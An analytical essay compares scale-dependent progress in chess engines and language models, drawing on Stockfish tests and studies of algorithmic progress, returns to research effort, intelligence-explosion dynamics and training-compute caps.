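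In hippke's data, the 941-point gap between Rebel and Stockfish 13 over 26 years averages 36 points per year. Consumer processors doubled in speed about every 1.9 years, so software added about 70 points per hardware doubling. On the Stockfish 8 ladder, the crossover, where a doubling of compute stops adding at least 70 points, falls somewhere between a few hundred thousand and a million nodes per move. A Pentium 75 could search 1.1 million nodes in three minutes, but only about 12,000 in two seconds. So the crossover came by about 1995 in slow games and later in fast ones.

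The formula also has a consequence for Christiano's ratios that didn't come up in the thread. Suppose new software adds the same number of points at every level of compute, enough to make up for multiplying log C by 1.5. The old engine then needs C^1.5 nodes wherever the new one needs C:

- new engine at 10,000 nodes: the old engine needs 1 million, a ratio of 100
- new engine at 100 million nodes: the old engine needs 1 trillion, a ratio of 10,000

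These ratios are the same as those in Christiano's example, which has an adaptation factor of 100, even though nobody has adapted this software to bigger computers. The second ratio is larger only because the old engine needs more compute to gain each rating point at a higher level of play.

Something similar happens in real engines. In the Stockfish developers' tests with one set of openings, version 17 was 165 points stronger than version 14 in 10-second games and 164 points stronger in 60-second games (both with small increments per move). The compute ratio still rose from about 6 to about 16. With another set of openings, the gap shrank from 108 to 72 points.

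These results contain both of Christiano's matches if we take 60 seconds as the normal pace for both versions. Stockfish 17 needs about 10 seconds to match Stockfish 14 at 60 seconds, an old-level ratio of 6. Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as long to match Stockfish 17 at 60 seconds, a modern-level ratio of 16. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives an adaptation factor of 2.7, with no change in hardware. A modern-level ratio above the old-level ratio is therefore weaker evidence of programmers adapting to bigger computers than it looks.

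### Is chess a good guide to AI?

Commenters on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* had already questioned whether people could learn much about AI from any chess result. One thought Christiano had selected for slow, steady progress, because a field gets a long and consistent record only if nobody solves it quickly. Christiano agreed that people started early on board games because there was an obvious simple thing to try. He thought the same was true of factoring large numbers and of SAT solving (finding out whether a logical formula can be made true), and only slightly less true of image recognition. In his view, chess differs from image recognition mainly because it kept one measure of performance while image researchers moved on to harder tasks, which makes the chess data cleaner but doesn't make chess a worse analogy.

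The same commenter argued that chess programs had improved through many small tricks, whereas in some fields a single paper cuts the compute requirement by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano knew of very few such cases in problems anyone cared about, and thought people had found those breakthroughs before they mattered. He said machine learning was also "a slow accumulation of little tricks". He was interested in fields with big breakthroughs and offered to fund similar studies of factoring. His reply is reasonable, but it relies on his impression of other fields, and the commenter named no specific breakthrough either.

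Chess has had at least one candidate for a breakthrough, the arrival of neural networks. In a September 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether neural networks made a noticeable jump in the graph of engine quality over time. For Stockfish they did. In the Computer Chess Index (2026) ratings, version 12, which introduced NNUE, gained 168 points over version 11 at the shortest time control, compared with 29 points for the release before it. At the longest time control the gains were 90 and 47 points, so the jump there was only about twice the gain from an ordinary release.

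Go is a harder case for Christiano. A commenter pointed out that KataGo, a neural-network Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core while considering a single line of play per move, and that older programs can't reach this level even on large clusters. The commenter attributed most of the improvement to hardware that made neural networks practical, and concluded that the experiment would reveal little about AI unless it dealt with training.

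Christiano replied that this would follow only if research on neural networks had nothing in common with other software research, and he had seen no evidence for that. If doubling research effort doubles performance in several unrelated fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks. If such returns turn out to be rare, he would be more skeptical of them in AI too, even if they had held so far. His argument supports studying chess as one field among many, but it gives little support for applying the 50-fold figure to AI.

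### Returns to research effort in Stockfish

hippke's experiments didn't measure how much work went into the software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found such data for Stockfish. They used a standard model from growth economics,

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ,

where A is software efficiency and I is research input. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. A larger β means that progress gets harder faster as the software improves, and a larger λ means that extra effort speeds it up more. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. In steady growth, this is how many times efficiency doubles each time research input doubles.

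Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Research input is then proportional to A, because doubling software efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run. The growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

The researchers measured research input by counting the tests completed each day on the Fishtest volunteer network. To measure efficiency, they used 255 Elo measurements from about 2013 to 2024 and converted each gain into a compute saving of exp(ΔElo/143), so 99 points count as one doubling. They then fitted a version of the model that allows for random variation and sudden jumps like the one from NNUE.

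They found λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83. The standard error on r was 0.15, so two standard errors either way give a range of about 0.5 to 1.1. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23% a year) would have given r = 2.4, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which presents the same work, calls the chess result weak evidence against runaway progress. The evidence is weak partly because the estimate is so close to 1. At the central values, each doubling of efficiency slows the growth rate by only about 6%, so software that had become 1,000 times more efficient would still be improving at 56% of its original rate.

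Chess also had the lowest central estimate of the five kinds of software the researchers examined. The others ranged from 1.1 for linear programming (a common type of optimization problem) to 3.5 for SAT solvers. Each of those relies on a single average growth rate and a count of published authors, so Epoch AI gives more weight to the Stockfish estimate.

The Stockfish estimate has an endogeneity problem because volunteers may run more tests when Stockfish has promising ideas to try. Testing and progress would then rise together even if the extra tests achieved little. To isolate the effect of testing, Erdil and colleagues looked for something that affects progress only through the amount of testing, but they found nothing suitable. They warn that the bias could make the estimate too high or too low.

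Counting tests also complicates takeoff forecasts, because each test uses computer time. If AI systems multiplied the number of researchers while the supply of computers stayed fixed, the number of tests might not rise in proportion. Epoch AI makes a similar point about AI research in general and adds that better hardware may have made much of the past software progress possible. Either problem would make a takeoff driven by software alone less likely than r suggests.

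The conversion from Elo to compute probably pushes the estimate the other way. The Elo gains come from old and new versions playing on modern machines, so the efficiency measure is closer in design to Christiano's modern-level ratio, but it is much smaller. The conversion's constant of 143 matches the Stockfish developers' rule that a 1% speedup is worth 1.43 points in longer games. The developers recommend this rule only for speedups below about 5%, but Erdil and colleagues applied the constant to gains of hundreds of points. For the 164-point gap between Stockfish 14 and 17, their formula gives a compute saving of about 3 times, while the developers' direct comparison gives about 16.

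This matters because r scales with the logarithm of the saving. If the whole record needed the same correction as this one pair of versions, r would be about 2.0 with the ratio of 16 and about 1.3 with the ratio of 6. Even the lower value would move chess from just below the threshold to just above it. However, older versions gained more from extra time, so the right correction for the full period is probably smaller.

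## The same question asked of language models

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text and adjusting it to reduce its errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. A new training method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach an older method's performance.

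Researchers had mostly treated the gain from algorithmic progress as a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treated it as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to perform as well as the old method with compute C. They have revised the paper since November 2025, so some commentators quote older figures.

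f(C) is the same ratio that Christiano's two matches sample, the old program's compute divided by the new program's at equal performance. If C is a typical budget from the old method's own day, f(C) is the old-level ratio. The modern-level ratio is f at the much larger C that the old method would need to match the new one on a modern budget. If f is constant, the two ratios are equal and there is no adaptation. If f rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent.

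### One multiplier for every scale

The best-known estimate assumed that f is constant. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the number of training tokens and the rest are constants. They then let each parameter and token count for exponentially more every year. The best fit had the compute needed for a given performance halving about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

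In this model, a year of progress helps small and large projects by the same factor. The researchers also tried versions in which the scaling exponents could change, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well, so the data didn't rule out scale-dependence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) later also assumed that the factor doesn't depend on scale, because there wasn't enough data to test this.

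Gundlach and colleagues give the total gain as 22,000-fold. That figure is a little loose, since halving every 8 months for a full eleven years gives 2^16.5, or about 93,000-fold. The uncertainty is far larger than this discrepancy, as the ends of the confidence interval correspond to gains of about 700-fold and 90-million-fold over eleven years.

### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, changing one component of a small Transformer at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. The Transformer is the architecture, introduced in 2017, that most language models now use. A better way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range gave the largest gain, 1.87-fold, followed by a better rule for adjusting the parameters, at 1.67-fold. A newer way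 of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and different schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments made less than 5% difference.

These gains also overlapped. The complete modern recipe needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the leading architecture before the Transformer, but multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 times less. Published estimates for improvements that were hard to test bring the total to about 76, including a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. At this small scale, a factor of 290 was still unaccounted for.

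They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. Loss has a floor of 1.9 that no model can get below, and the loss above that floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers, where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's compute advantage by 10^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or 1.9. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor. Reaching 2.5 above the floor takes the LSTM about 100 times more compute than reaching 3.4, and the Transformer's advantage there was 29-fold, which is roughly 7.9 × 1.9². At 2017 compute levels, the advantage is about 77-fold.

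The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake about how to divide training compute between model size and data. Guidelines from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, put most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla scaling laws showed that developers should increase model size and data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of 1.2× at 10^20 operations and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22, their figure for 2023. If the formula still holds at 10^25, the gain is about 46×. They assume that developers followed the Kaplan guidelines, which is unclear for many models.

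Their reconstruction for 2023 is:

- LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan scaling: 352
- Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling: 3.7
- everything else they counted: 2.6
- total: about 3,360

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 3,360-fold gain falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but this gap may not need explaining. A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years means the compute required halved every 11 months, which is well inside the confidence interval of Ho and colleagues.

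At 10^16 operations, roughly a 2013 budget on the compute trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, the same inventions might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 20. Dividing the modern-level ratio of 3,360 by this old-level ratio of 20 gives an adaptation factor of about 170. A small developer would have gained less from ten years of better algorithms than from ten years of Moore's law, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate at 32-fold.

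### Growth that depends on the starting point

Scale-dependence also makes an annual rate of progress ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who invents nothing new but trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. The developer's efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind at each new scale. If the baseline is an ordinary "dense" Transformer instead, the growth rate is 0%, because the gain is a constant factor of 2.

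The 0% figure depends on the mixture-of-experts gain being constant, which is doubtful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. If either is right, the series also improves against dense Transformers, and the scale-dependent share of past progress is higher than 88%.

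### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extend the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. Even the 29-fold figure seems to involve some extrapolation. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM took about 10^17 operations to train, but the fitted LSTM line doesn't reach the loss used for that figure until about 8 × 10^17.

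Small errors in slope can change the total greatly over such distances. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total. I therefore put much more weight on the direction of the result than on the figure of 3,360.

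The slopes could also be wrong if the LSTMs were poorly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs to guide them. If the larger LSTMs were further from their best settings than the small ones, the experiment exaggerates the scale-dependence.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It sorts inventions into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. In its experiments, three compute-independent inventions together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones hurt small models and had almost no net effect on the larger models tested, so the experiments never reached a scale where these inventions helped.

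Their estimate of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer comes from published translation results. For example, the best earlier English-to-German model took 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train, and a Transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10^18, a ratio of 23. This comparison shows a large gain at one scale, but not whether the gain grows with scale. Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, guesses in a summary titled *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

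### Better data as a rival explanation

Some of what people call algorithmic progress may be better training data, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, and now use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, found this plausible. Tenfold progress a year would imply a million-fold gain between GPT-2 (2019) and DeepSeek-V3 (2024), and Ho thought the two models didn't look different enough for algorithms alone to explain it.

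The most direct test is in Patel and Han's *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data* (2026). They combined training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain, and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

Those two gains multiply to 44-fold, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. So the improvements overlap considerably when measured in compute, even though Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent. Their oldest recipe is GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the biggest item in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity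 to learn from mediocre text.

How much progress better training data can explain depends on how performance is measured. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that Ho and colleagues measured prediction of fixed texts, where better data helps only slightly. It helps much more on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Scale-dependence is therefore the better explanation for the 8-month halving time, while data could explain much of the faster progress on benchmarks.

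Anson Ho's best guess is that software progress cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. His estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem solver, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. He thinks data and scale-dependence both matter but isn't sure they account for all of the progress. Models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is some evidence for the role of data.

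### Would fixed hardware stop an intelligence explosion?

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster while computer hardware stays fixed. In the simple model used for Stockfish, this requires returns to research effort above 1. Anson Ho notes that some estimates of these returns for AI assume threefold progress a year. Assuming tenfold progress instead would roughly double the estimates, since ln 10/ln 3 is 2.1. But if much of the progress came from larger training runs, the estimates attribute to research some gains that would not occur on fixed hardware. On balance, Ho came to think an explosion less likely, though still possible.

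Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version of the problem:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 1,000, raising A from 10 to 1,000 raises capability from 10,000 to 1 million. Raising A any further achieves nothing until someone builds more computers.

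Their main calibration leaves this effect out. It implies self-sustaining acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point, because Anthropic staff reported a fourfold speedup after 16 points of progress and 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. They think fourfold is probably too high, but that the return per point has been rising. If algorithms help less when training compute is fixed, the threshold would be above 15%.

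Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reply to this. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit bigger computers because they expected to have bigger computers. If compute stopped growing, they would look for better ways to use what they had, though past data can't show how much they would find. Christiano made a similar point about chess when he warned that the first match understates progress if nobody is still writing engines for tiny machines.

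Forethought gives a different reason why scale-dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute opens up a new pool of useful algorithms, an explosion that starts at 10^32 operations per training run might have many available that don't work at 10^27. This seems to me to justify wider uncertainty more than a higher estimate, because the new pool could just as easily be small.

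Better data might also get around the limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow the feedback loop without stopping it.

### Caps on training compute

Some proposals for slowing AI would limit the size of the largest training runs. One draft international agreement that Forethought discusses sets the limit at 10^24 operations. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so after five years a run at the limit could achieve what initially took 3^5, or 243, times as much compute. The draft therefore also calls for restrictions on algorithm research.

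If progress at a fixed scale is slower, the cap lasts longer and the case for restricting research is weaker. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, five years of progress would raise efficiency about 10-fold. Their rate comes from much smaller runs, so this only illustrates how much the answer depends on the rate. In Forethought's own comparison, based on an older version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, efficiency doubles every 13 months at a constant 10^18 operations and every 7 months when compute grows. Nearly all of the gain at constant compute comes from the single switch to Transformers.

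The opposite policy, in which compute keeps growing while governments hold back algorithmic progress, looks harder. Forethought's example is the *AI 2040* plan, under which training runs would grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035. An algorithm that is barely better than its rivals today could be 100 times better at that scale, and its advantage would then be clear even in a clumsy implementation.

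A compute cap would still leave room for progress below it. Sanderson and colleagues conclude from their 3.5-fold gain that hardware controls alone can't stop improvement. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute drives most advances at the frontier, but that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where it makes existing capabilities cheaper. This helps both ordinary users and people who want to misuse those capabilities. Developers under a cap might find such gains harder to achieve if the gains partly depend on learning from larger models.

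### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

The LSTM result has much the same form as the toy chess formula, where an old engine needs C^1.5 nodes to match a new one using C. The LSTM's compute grows in proportion to C^1.39 (0.093/0.067 = 1.39). The pattern also fits Xu's idea that each algorithm has a limited range of compute it can use well. As in chess, a rising ratio doesn't prove that anyone designed the new method for bigger budgets. On the trend Gundlach and colleagues use, budgets in 2017 were nearly 5,000 times smaller than in 2023.

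The Transformer does suit modern hardware in another way. An LSTM has to process tokens one after another, while a Transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, so it makes better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. Counting operations doesn't capture this advantage, much as hippke's single-threaded matches didn't capture the gains from multiple processors.

Chess engines and language models differ mainly in when the computing happens. A chess engine uses its compute on each move, so hippke could weaken Stockfish by giving it less time and measure twelve halvings with the same program. A language model's developers use the training compute before anyone uses the model, so each point on the curve requires training a new model. To test the modern-level ratio directly, someone would have to train an LSTM, an architecture that developers have largely abandoned,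 with about 4 × 10^25 operations (3,360 × 1.3 × 10^22). That is nearly half the size of the largest runs in the *AI 2040* plan's starting year.

Training data is also part of the comparison for language models, because almost everything they can do is learned. In chess, Christiano could hope to leave out learned heuristics such as NNUE.

Newer language models are more like chess engines because they work through a problem at length before answering, using compute on each question as an engine does on each move. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change helped about as much as 10 times more pretraining compute, at a substantially higher cost per answer. Their f(C) counts only the operations used in training, so it leaves out both the gain and the cost.
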